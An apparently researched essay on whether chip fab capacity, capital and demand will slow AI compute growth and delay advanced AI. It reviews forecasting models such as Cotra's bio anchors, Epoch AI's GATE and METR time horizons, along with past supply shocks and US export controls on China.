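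The Information takes the opposite view, that capital rather than compute is emerging as the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of up to $50 billion per gigawatt, and a McKinsey projection of 156 gigawatts of data center demand by 2030, which together could require almost $7 trillion. But the largest buyers would spend $7 trillion from 2026 to 2030 if they spent $770 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, then increased their spending by 30% a year. Smaller cloud companies, whose executives The Information interviewed, have more reason to worry about money because they can't draw on profits from businesses like search or online retail.

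### Demand for AI output

Lenders will keep lending only if customers want what the chips produce. Companies measure a language model's output in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them is growing 3.4-fold.

On the supply side, Epoch AI calculated how fast Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could run Kimi K2.6, a large open model, and adjusted the result to match real tests. At the end of 2025, all the chips of these two types could together have produced 20 billion tokens a second on short requests, but only 500 million on the very long requests typical of some coding agents.

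The researchers had only rough indicators of demand. Google's token traffic and an estimate for all providers had both grown about tenfold in a year. They also estimated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, those engineers would use 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. Supply was therefore ample for short requests but perhaps already too small for long ones. Even a fivefold surplus would last only about 18 months if demand grew tenfold a year and supply grew 3.4-fold.

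However, token counts are a poor measure of what customers will pay. Many tokens come from small, cheap models or from free services such as search summaries, and falling prices have encouraged some of the growth. If token use rises tenfold while the average price falls 60%, spending rises only fourfold. The estimate is good evidence that new chips won't soon sit idle, but revenue is a better guide to whether they will earn back their cost.

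### Can AI revenue raise the ceiling?

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). It had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. The labs keep less than this total, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies and then pays them a share. Growth may be slowing, since revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter but took about four months to double again.

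Revenue on this scale makes $1 trillion of capital spending look less reckless. To earn back that sum over six years with a 10% return, buyers need about $230 billion a year, plus the cost of electricity and staff. Generative AI as a whole was bringing in close to $200 billion a year by August, and the spending also supports advertising and ordinary cloud services. But each further year of investment requires at least another $230 billion a year, so revenue has to keep growing even if spending doesn't.

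If revenue keeps tripling each year, it could nearly keep up with spending that grows 3.1-fold, and the optimists' arithmetic works for as long as that continues. You and Bye calculate that six more years of tripling would make the leading labs' revenue as large as today's world economy. They treat this as a sign that either the growth will slow or AI will transform the economy.

Even much faster economic growth would let buyers sustain fourfold growth in compute for only about one more year. Suppose AI raised the growth of world output from 5% to 30% a year, far beyond anything on record. The spending needed would then reach 26% of output in the fourth year and 62% in the fifth. In the earlier table, it reached 21% in the third year and 61% in the fourth.

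AI that could do much of people's work would be a stronger reason to spend more. Earning back $9.5 trillion takes about $2.2 trillion a year, less than 4% of the $60 trillion the world's workers earn annually. Investors might gladly fund that $9.5 trillion if they were confident the next models could do the work.

But they would have to decide before seeing those models. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, has said that small changes in growth make it hard to predict how much compute a lab will need even one or two years ahead (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's CFO reveals the compute gamble that could sink any AI company*, 2026). A lab that grows 10% a month will be almost 10 times as large in two years, while one that grows 13% a month will be 19 times as large. If a lab buys compute for 13% growth and grows 10%, it pays for about twice what it needs. Fab owners face the same uncertainty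 over three to five years, and no lab has yet offered to take on most of that risk for them.

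## Models linking chip supply to the date of advanced AI

Growth in AI compute will probably slow within a few years, as spare wafers and the leading labs' room to expand run out. How long that would delay advanced AI depends on how a forecaster connects compute to capabilities. Most timeline models estimate how much compute some level of AI requires, then find the year when a developer could have it. The early models assumed a developer could buy any number of chips at the going price. Forecasters have only recently tried to account for the years it takes to build a fab.

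### Cotra's forecast of 2020

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, released the draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra asked how much compute a developer would need to train such a system with 2020 methods, and when someone could afford it.

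Nobody could measure the compute directly, so Cotra estimated it from six comparisons based on the human brain. She weighted the six estimates by plausibility and left the remaining 10% of the weight for the possibility that all of them are far too low. The table follows Epoch AI's 2022 summary, *Grokking bioanchors*.

| Basis of the estimate | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
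| A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 1e28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 1e32 | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 1e33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within about 12 days | 3e34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within about 30 years | 1e37 | 20% |
| All the computation in animals' neurons during evolution | 1e41 | 10% |

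"Feedback" here means how much experience a network needs before its trainers can tell whether a change has improved it. Cotra considered this the most uncertain part of the estimate.

Cotra extended three trends to estimate when a developer could afford that much compute. The price of compute would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. Together, these projections gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, and Cotra named 2050 as the median.

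Fab economics enters this model mainly through the two caps. The price floor acts as a physical limit, but at the assumed rate prices take about 50 years to reach it, so it hardly affects a forecast for 2050. The spending cap is an economic limit that takes effect in the early 2040s. After that, effective compute (compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) grows about 1.8 times a year instead of 2.5 times. By this arithmetic, removing the spending cap would move a date of 2050 only about three years earlier.

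The model has no capacity limit, so a developer with enough money gets the chips in the same year and at the trend price, no matter how many rivals are also buying.

### What the forecast got wrong

Cotra's chip forecasts came close on both spending and price. This assessment comes from *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, which uses John Crox's comparison of earlier forecasts with data from Epoch AI. Her large error was in algorithms, which she expected to improve about 30% a year but which improved about 200%. Effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of 3.6, and algorithms account for about three quarters of that gap on a logarithmic scale.

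GPT-3 took about 1e23 FLOP to train, and the estimate to which Cotra gave the most weight is 3e34 FLOP. Effective compute would grow from the first figure to the second in about 21 years at the slower rate and 11 years at the faster one.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 system fell 44-fold in seven years. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers couldn't aim at it as directly as at an image test. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simple gains.

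In 2022 Cotra moved the median to about 2040 and put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 35%. Her main reason was that she now thought AI able to automate most AI research would be enough, because it would soon produce the remaining capabilities. She also found that a dollar had bought almost ten times as much compute in 2020 as the report assumed. At growth of 3.6 times a year, that difference amounts to less than two years. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she revised toward faster progress again, writing that her January forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative.

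Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model in 2023 to include AI's contribution to AI research, and got a median of 2043. Crox got 2030 from the same model using Epoch AI's newer figures. A tenfold error in the price of chips thus mattered less than an error in the rate at which algorithms improve. A forecaster estimating how much a shortage of fabs would delay AI therefore also has to estimate how it would affect research on algorithms.

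### GATE and the $25 trillion

Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), lets AI pay for its own growth. Investment buys compute, compute automates tasks, automation raises the world's output, and part of the output goes into more compute. The model represents the limits of the chip industry as a cost that rises with haste. If x is the new compute added in a year as a share of the existing stock, buyers pay this multiple of the ordinary price:

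((1 + a·x)^χ − 1) / (χ·a·x)

The parameters a and χ determine how quickly the cost climbs, and Epoch AI considers values of χ above 2. With the illustrative values a = 1 and χ = 3, the cost per added chip is 1.3 times the ordinary price if the stock grows by 30%, 2.3 times if it doubles, and 37 times if it grows tenfold.

Epoch AI justifies the steep costs partly by the 1.6 to 2.2 years it takes to build a fab. The equation, however, includes no delay, so a buyer who pays 37 times the ordinary price gets the chips at once. In 2026, ASML's customers could not have bought ten times as many EUV machines at any price.

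GATE also replaces investors with a planner who knows how AI will develop and maximizes the value of the world's consumption over time. With default settings, this planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of world output. Potlogea and Ho (2025) explain this figure in *AI and explosive growth redux*. The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, so getting AI that can do all of their work six months sooner would be worth about $25 trillion.

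Potlogea and Ho, who helped to develop GATE, doubted its numbers. The default settings also give world economic growth of 23% in 2027, which they considered extremely unlikely. The presenters of *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model, were just as sceptical. When Potlogea and Ho let investors capture only part of the benefit from research, the model's figure for 2025 investment barely changed. When they also made investors unsure whether AI could ever automate more than 30% of tasks, the figure fell to about 15% of world output, which is still far more than anyone invested. They could not say which missing factor explained most of the difference.

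The chip industry's capacity would probably have prevented the sum GATE calculates for 2025 from being spent usefully. That sum is 34 times what the four largest buyers plan to spend in 2026, but using every advanced wafer made in 2025 for AI chips would have raised their output only about eightfold. Most of the remaining money would have pushed up prices or paid for fabs that open years later. GATE is better evidence of how valuable full automation would be than of how much anyone could usefully have spent in 2025.

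GATE's dates are less extreme. With median parameters, it predicts AGI in 2034, according to the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a rival model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*.

### Investors who wait for results

Investors don't know whether the next generation of AI will pay off. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), written by Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho for Epoch AI, argues that investors will therefore scale up in steps. They might pay for a tenfold increase in compute, wait for the product to reach customers, and look at the revenue before deciding on the next step, rather than pay for a thousandfold increase at once. Larger steps also take longer because they require new construction further up the supply chain.

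| Main constraint | A lab's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

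The estimate for upgrading a fab is 12 to 18 months to get the machines, mostly from ASML, plus the time to install them and reach a good yield. For a new fab, Edelman and Ho start with about three years of construction, based on TSMC's Arizona site, and add time for permits and preparation. The total is close to TSMC's figure of three to five years.

Edelman and Ho estimate from the table that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that amount was growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Accounting for longer lead times, Edelman and Ho expect it to reach a trillion around 2035.

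Going from $15 billion to a trillion dollars takes less than two tenfold steps, so one extra year for each step would delay the date by only about two years. The delay reaches five years because the waits accumulate, which happens only if investors finish one step before they commit to the next. A company confident about demand can order further ahead. If it orders chips for 2030 in 2026, a four-year lead time doesn't slow its growth. A long lead time therefore slows growth mainly by making each order riskier.

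Edelman and Ho acknowledge this weakness. Better benchmarks, for instance, might show investors what a model will earn before anyone deploys it. A determined builder can also shorten lead times, they note, as xAI did when it built its Colossus data center in 122 days. They think the true effect might be half as large as they estimate, though they are confident of its direction. They put the effect at eight months per tenfold increase in one part of the article and a year elsewhere. The argument applies to a lab's whole stock of compute, so they expected that training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two.

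The argument is compatible with Epoch AI's more optimistic *AI in 2030*, because investors may decline to fund what engineers could build. That report, too, cited a change in investor sentiment as a credible reason growth might depart from the trend.

### Spending in 2026 compared with the prediction

So far, the slowdown hasn't happened. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, to about $50 billion. Growth of 2.2 times would have brought it to $36 billion. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the size of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of 3.3 times a year.

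Investors have also been less cautious than Edelman and Ho assumed, and companies are placing new orders before they have seen the results of their previous ones. Anthropic's lenders agreed to finance chips worth several times its annual revenue, and Alphabet signed $924 billion of purchase commitments, some of which run into the 2030s.

Spending in 2026 is a weak test, however, because most of the predicted delay comes near the end of the decade. Buyers also avoided the longest lead time in the table. The four largest together already spend more than $300 billion a year, enough to require new fabs on Edelman and Ho's scale, but they got most of their chips from existing fabs by displacing other products.

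*Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, a 2026 post on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, shows how much they relied on this. It breaks down the growth in a leading lab's compute, about threefold a year, as follows:

1.4 (better chips) × 1.2 (new fabs) × 1.8 (wafers taken from other products) ≈ 3

The last factor, AI's share of wafers, can't keep growing for long. The post puts that share at 60% for 3 nm wafers, rising to 86% by the end of 2027. That increase multiplies compute by only 1.4, and going from 86% to 100% would multiply it by less than 1.2. Once the share stops growing, compute grows about 1.7 times a year unless the lab takes chips from other AI users. If compute per unit of silicon improves only 12% a year, as it did from the H100 to Blackwell, that growth would be about 1.3 times a year.

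The slowdown could thus come a little later and be sharper than Edelman and Ho expected. *Slowdown After 2028* reaches a similar date on financial grounds, arguing that funding can't sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. Otherwise, the industry would need until about 2050 to repeat this decade's growth in the compute used for pretraining, the stage when a model learns from large amounts of text.

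### From slower compute to later dates

To estimate how long a slowdown in compute growth would delay advanced AI, a forecaster needs a measure of capability. The most common one is the time horizon, which the research organization METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time at tasks that take a human expert an hour. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of a working month. At the past rate of one doubling every 218 days, eight doublings would take 4.8 years, or 9.6 years if each doubling took twice as long. METR expected limits on compute to slow the trend somewhat and extra investment in algorithms to make up part of the loss.

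Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculated how large the effect might be. They assume that the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. Algorithms improve when researchers run experiments, which also need compute, and each improvement is harder to find than the last. When compute grows steadily, algorithmic progress settles at a rate proportional to that growth. With the parameters they cite, the result is:

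growth in time horizon = 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) × growth in compute

The growth rates here are logarithmic. The 0.454 means that 1% more effective training compute lengthens the time horizon by about 0.45%. The 1 is the direct effect of larger training runs, and the 0.95 is the effect of better algorithms from more experiments. If compute grows 3.8 times a year, the time horizon doubles about every seven months, as it did from 2019 to 2025. If the growth rate of compute halves, the doubling time becomes about 14 months.

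Whitfill and colleagues applied this relationship to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the past trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% reliability | 7 years |

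Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. An AI that would have arrived before 2028 isn't delayed. If AI companies can't take more wafers from other products, growth falls to 1.7 times a year, and the same formula gives a doubling time of about 18 months. A milestone that was two years away when compute growth slowed would then take about five years.

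The evidence can't fully confirm the formula. Compute and time horizons have both grown at steady rates, so the historical record can't show whether compute or the passage of time lengthened the horizons, just as it can't separate Moore's law from an experience curve. Whitfill and colleagues therefore tested two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which models of different sizes share the same algorithms. Over about four orders of magnitude of training compute, the time horizon rose roughly as predicted. This tests only the direct effect of larger training runs, while the part that comes from experiments, almost half of the total, rests on an assumption.

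Returns to compute also seemed to fall slightly for the largest models in the test. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay for one-week tasks grew from two years to seven. A model in which human researchers also contribute to algorithms gives slightly smaller delays. In that model, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

Recent progress is a reason to expect shorter delays for these milestones. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) used a shorter doubling time of 170 days and put month-long tasks at 80% reliability about four years away, around when compute growth was likely to slow. On that trend, the milestone that Whitfill and colleagues project will be delayed by seven years would arrive before most of the slowdown.

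### Can better algorithms replace compute?

One objection is that labs short of chips would put more effort into algorithms. Algorithms have recently improved about threefold a year, which is worth as much as tripling the number of chips each year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate a similar 3.5-fold a year, though their 95% interval runs from about 2 to 37.

But finding better algorithms also takes compute, because researchers have to test their ideas, and some methods that work in a small model fail in a large one. Whitfill and colleagues assume that only about a tenth of a lab's research compute goes into training runs and the rest is available for experiments. Edelman and Ho also expect a slowdown in compute to lead to fewer or smaller experiments, and therefore fewer discoveries.

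The table shows how much depends on this, assuming that compute and algorithms have each been improving threefold a year, that compute growth then slows to 1.7 times a year, and that capabilities depend only on effective compute.

| Response of algorithmic progress | Yearly gain from algorithms | Growth in effective compute | Time to a milestone that was 4 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues as before | 3.0 times | 5.0 times | 5.4 years |
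| Slows half as much as compute | 2.2 times | 3.8 times | 6.6 years |
| Slows as much as compute | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8.5 years |

Even if algorithmic progress is unaffected, the milestone arrives more than a year late. If it depends on compute as much as Whitfill and colleagues assume, the delay is over four years. The actual delay is probably between these two estimates, because researchers who can't run every experiment will choose the most promising ones and look for ideas they can test with little compute.

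A stronger version of the objection is that AI systems might improve algorithms fast enough to speed up their own further improvement, so progress could accelerate even with a fixed number of chips. Whitfill and colleagues assume this does not happen, and say that their model holds only until such a process begins. The delays in their model are therefore best read as what happens if AI research remains limited by compute.

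The AI Futures Project's model includes a slowdown in compute growth, and in most of its simulations software contributes more than half of the progress toward AGI. The group's central milestone is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading lab would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

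The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains such early dates with a simplified calculation. Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes programmers at leading labs twice as fast, that the gain over normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Much of the evidence comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. Brendan Halstead, another forecaster, thought the full model was too confident and lowered the probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

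If Kokotajlo's forecast is right, new fabs will have almost no effect on when an automated coder arrives. A fab begun in late 2026 would reach full output between 2029 and 2031, so the chips used to train the automated coder would have to come from fabs that already exist or are nearly finished. Investing in new fabs today will affect when advanced AI arrives only if it doesn't arrive before the 2030s.

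### What happens after it arrives

Even if chip supply hardly affected when advanced AI arrives, it would affect the pace of change afterward. A company can freely copy a trained model, but each copy needs chips to run on. Suppose that 100 million H100-equivalents each run one AI worker. The number of workers would reach a billion in about two years if the stock of chips tripled every year, and in a little over four years if it grew 1.7 times a year. More efficient software could shorten both times.

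Advanced AI that arrives early won't necessarily bring a quick transformation. In the first row of the last table, where algorithms keep improving at their old rate, the AI arrives after 5.4 years of slower growth in compute. The lab then has about a fifth as much compute as it would have had after four years of tripling. In the last row, the AI arrives three years later, but the lab has the full amount of compute. The sooner algorithms make advanced AI possible, the fewer chips there will be to run it, though the same algorithms might also reduce the compute each copy needs.

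Once AI is this advanced, the economic limit on fabs would largely disappear. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* estimates that if one H100 could do the work of a software engineer, it could rent for over $250,000 a year, about 15 times the recent market rate. Competition among millions of these AI engineers might lower that price. Fab owners would no longer need to worry about empty factories, but new fabs would still take years to build, so at first higher prices would mostly determine who gets the existing chips.

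AI research might speed up before those fabs are ready. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, the step from AI that can replace human AI researchers to AI far more capable than the best people sometimes takes only months. In others, progress slows until more compute is available. Automating coding helps less as a lab runs short of compute for experiments, so the fastest cases depend on AI becoming much better at choosing which experiments to run. The Q2.5 update added the time a lab needs to train a new model before it can benefit from a new algorithm, which made the very fastest cases less likely.

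AI could also speed up the chip industry itself. The Samsung engineer estimated that manufacturing capacity would grow only 20% to 30% faster, but the effect would be larger if Negele and colleagues are right about the shortage of skilled people. This objection applies mostly to the period after advanced AI arrives, because AI that can do the work of process engineers would already be close to the milestone these models try to date. Chip design is a partial exception, since today's AI can already help with it.

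The AI Futures Project leaves automated chip design and production out of its model and adjusts for them by judgment. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the model, wrote in 2025 that chip automation has longer lead times than software research but might make a substantial difference within a year. Partly for this reason, he put the chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence within three years at 60%, up from the model's 43%. Halstead thinks that if chip automation were included, the step from an automated coder to AI that outperforms top human experts would be quite unlikely to take more than five years. He therefore capped the length of this step in each simulation at two, five or ten years, or not at all, with equal probability. The two-year cap is shorter than the time TSMC now needs to build a fab and bring it to full output. Under that cap, either AI builds fabs much faster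 than people do, or the step happens mostly on chips from existing fabs.

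## Supply shocks and export controls as tests of a chokepoint

If advanced AI needs far more chips than the world has today, the governments that control chip factories might be able to decide when it arrives. Gwern made that argument in 2012 in *Slowing Moore's Law*. Three accidents in the electronics industry offer some evidence on how easily the hardware supply can falter, and since 2022 the United States has tried to restrict one country's supply.

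### The case for regulating fabs

Gwern was mainly concerned with brain emulation, which means running a detailed software copy of a human brain. Some researchers consider it dangerous, and Gwern asked whether governments could delay it. The argument has four steps:

1. Progress in some kinds of software, including AI, depends on cheaper and faster hardware.
2. A few companies make nearly all advanced chips, in a small number of huge fabs.
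3. Economies of scale keep production concentrated, so regulation wouldn't scatter it among many small fabs.
4. States can therefore slow the software by regulating the fabs.

Brain emulation depends most on hardware, because it needs enormous computing power however clever the programmers are. Gwern accepted that other kinds of AI might need much less if researchers found efficient algorithms. Today's AI depends only partly on the supply of chips, since better algorithms can make up for some of a shortage.

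The claim that fabs are few has become truer since 2012, with only three companies left at the leading edge.

Gwern argued that if regulation pushed companies into smaller fabs, the higher costs of those fabs would slow progress. That reasoning is weaker for AI chips, because their buyers could easily afford the output of an inefficient fab. Production is concentrated today less because small fabs are expensive than because EUV machines and people who know how to run an advanced process are scarce. A fab would also be hard to hide, because it needs a huge building, a great deal of water and a lot of electricity (55 to 65 megawatts for one that Gwern describes). Illegal drug makers, by contrast, can work in small laboratories with century-old methods.

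Anthony Berglas, a computer scientist, proposed making it illegal to produce faster chips, though he later stopped believing that such limits could work. Such a ban would do less now than it would have in 2012, because most of the recent growth in AI compute came from making more chips. A government that froze chip designs but let companies build more fabs would slow the growth of AI compute without stopping it.

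Slowing chip progress would make computing more expensive for everyone, including people in poor countries, and Gwern didn't claim it would be wise. Gwern also pointed out that Moore's law had never faced a serious test, because it had held through decades when governments subsidised chip research and no major war reached chip-making countries.

### A resin fire and a flicker of voltage

On July 4, 1993, an explosion at a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Niihama, Japan, stopped production of an epoxy resin that chipmakers used to package memory chips. A newspaper at the time reported the plant's share of world supply as 60%, while Jim Handy, a memory analyst, later put it at over 90%. Speculators rushed to buy memory, and within four weeks the average price for immediate delivery rose from $39 to $89 a megabyte. Large computer makers with long-term contracts paid much less, about $55 for memory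 that had cost them $37 in May.

According to Handy, chipmakers found plenty of substitutes for the resin within a week, yet the memory shortage lasted until the end of 1995. Handy's explanation is that a shortage was already developing and the fire brought it on suddenly. The case suggests that buyers can turn a brief interruption into a severe shortage by hoarding. It is weak evidence that one fire held back an industry for years, even though memory prices stayed on a plateau from 1993 to about 1997.

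A much smaller accident occurred at Toshiba in December 2010, when the voltage at a flash memory plant dipped for about 0.07 seconds. The plant needed two days to return to full operation. The research firm iSuppli estimated that this cut production by 20% for the quarter and world production by 7.5%. A 20% loss is 18 days of output, far more than the two days of disruption, so most of it probably came from wafers that were partway through the process when the voltage dipped. In June 2019, a 13-minute outage at a fab that Toshiba shared with Western Digital cut the world's flash output for the quarter by an estimated 16%.

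A processor wafer also spends months in the fab, so a similar failure at TSMC could ruin weeks of AI chip production. But these accidents destroyed wafers and left the factories standing. Gwern gives no evidence that flash prices departed from their trend for long in either case.

### The Thai floods and the price of disks

In October 2011, floods in Thailand hit an area with a quarter of the world's capacity to make hard disks. Western Digital restarted one plant in December and others in March. World shipments recovered by September 2012, but prices took much longer. Gwern had bought a 1.5-terabyte disk for $51 in March 2011 and kept tracking the price of the cheapest disks. The table converts these prices into gigabytes per dollar and compares them with two possible trends, the yearly doubling that Gwern assumed and a rise of 35% a year, which matches the costs of the storage company Backblaze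 from 2009 to 2011.

| Date | Actual | Doubling every year | Rising 35% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2011 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| March 2012 | 17 | 59 | 40 |
| March 2013 | 22 | 118 | 53 |
| March 2014 | 30 | 235 | 72 |
| August 2014 | 33 | 314 | 82 |

A dollar bought no more storage in March 2014 than three years earlier. If Gwern's trend had held, a dollar would have bought almost ten times as much storage by August 2014 as it actually did, compared with only about 2.5 times as much on Backblaze's trend. Much of the apparent damage from the floods therefore depends on using Gwern's faster trend, which at least one large buyer, Backblaze, had not seen even before the floods.

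Backblaze's later records help separate the effect of the floods from other causes. It paid 4 cents a gigabyte in September 2011, as much as 6 cents during the shortage, and 4 cents again in September 2013. If costs had then resumed falling at the old rate of about 26% a year, Backblaze would have paid about 1.5 cents in January 2017. Instead, costs fell only about 14% a year, and it paid about 3 cents. The floods explain fairly well why the price was no lower in 2013 than in 2011, but they don't easily explain why costs fell more slowly long after the plants had reopened.

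Technology and competition are more likely causes. By 2017, 6-terabyte disks had been on sale for at least three years but still cost more per gigabyte than 4-terabyte disks, although larger models had always become cheaper per gigabyte in the past. The number of disk makers had also fallen to three, and Seagate and Western Digital were absorbing rivals at the time of the floods. The remaining companies had less reason to cut prices, and customers were moving from desktop computers to tablets, which don't use hard disks.

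AI chip production is concentrated, as disk production was, but losing a fab would be worse than losing a disk plant. Accelerator designers can't move a chip to another manufacturer as quickly as disk buyers could switch brands, and replacing a fab would take years, while disk makers restored flooded plants within months. However, AI buyers would pay almost anything to restore supply, and TSMC could afford to rebuild. In 2012, Gwern doubted that a contract manufacturer could survive the loss of one or two fabs, but TSMC's cash and securities would now pay for about four new ones.

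Fast growth also shortens the setback. If sales of AI computing power are growing 2.5-fold a year, losing a quarter of production sets the industry back less than four months. Losing most of TSMC's production would be more serious, because no other company could replace that output.

None of these accidents tests regulation directly, because everyone involved tries to restore production after an accident. A government that wants to hold production down has to keep companies from restoring it, year after year.

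### Controls on China since 2022

The US controls on China come closer to such a test, although they aim to keep chips from a rival, not to slow AI everywhere. On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricted sales of advanced AI chips, computers containing them and chipmaking equipment. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised those rules after Nvidia had designed slightly weaker chips for Chinese buyers. In December 2024, the bureau added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the controls, as AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* recounts.

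US policy on chip exports loosened the following year. In December 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell China its H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as an H100 but more and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. The bureau now decides case by case on exports of certain chips that it would previously have been expected to refuse. Under the rule, a seller may ship China at most half as many of a given chip as it ships to US customers, and must not divert fab capacity that would otherwise supply those customers.

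By early March, Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s for China, according to IFP, a US policy institute. It then reportedly stopped because Beijing had not yet approved the imports, and used the capacity to make Rubin chips for US customers. Production was to resume once China approved the imports. The episode shows that during a shortage, export controls mostly change who gets the compute rather than how much the world has, because Nvidia can sell the same factory capacity elsewhere.

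Rented chips were a larger gap. The controls covered shipments to China, but a Chinese company could rent Nvidia chips in a data center in Malaysia. A new US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, tries to close this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the main changes:

- Sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data center in the world that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.
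- Data centers that already do so must obtain a licence within 90 days, or by mid-February 2027.
- Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, with an exception for US companies operating there.
- The bureau formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that it had never enforced.

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance. This is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which comes to 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips could do about half of GPT-4's training computation in six months. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips to run a small service or experiment, but not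 to train a frontier model.

Enforcement has been uneven. US authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, but in November 2026 the treasury secretary said the department had been late to restrict sales to the company. President Trump suggested the delay may have been meant to protect relations with China. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive that month, after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head.

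### What China can make for itself

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, and SMIC makes most of their processor dies. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s. Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of Epoch AI's range.

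Without EUV machines, SMIC relies on repeated exposures with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Its best process in volume production fits about 113 million transistors per square millimeter, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Yields are low and costs are high, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei still can't match Nvidia on AI chips, says CFR report*.

Neither company publishes its yields, but Huawei's designs offer a clue. Its 2025 chip had two dies of about 665 square millimeters, while the 2026 model has two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them because large dies are more likely to contain a defect. In a simple model, the share of good dies is:

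yield = e^(−defects per unit area × die area)

Assuming 0.2 defects per square centimeter, 26% of the larger dies and 45% of the smaller ones would work. A wafer of smaller dies would therefore provide 70% more working silicon, but each chip would have less computing power.

At the prices Epoch AI assumes, Nvidia's B300 does 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's Ascend 950DT, although the two move about as much data per dollar. A government could cover a difference of that size with subsidies, but it could not as easily make up for a shortage of memory, which currently limits Huawei more than money does.

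| Ascend model | Main source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

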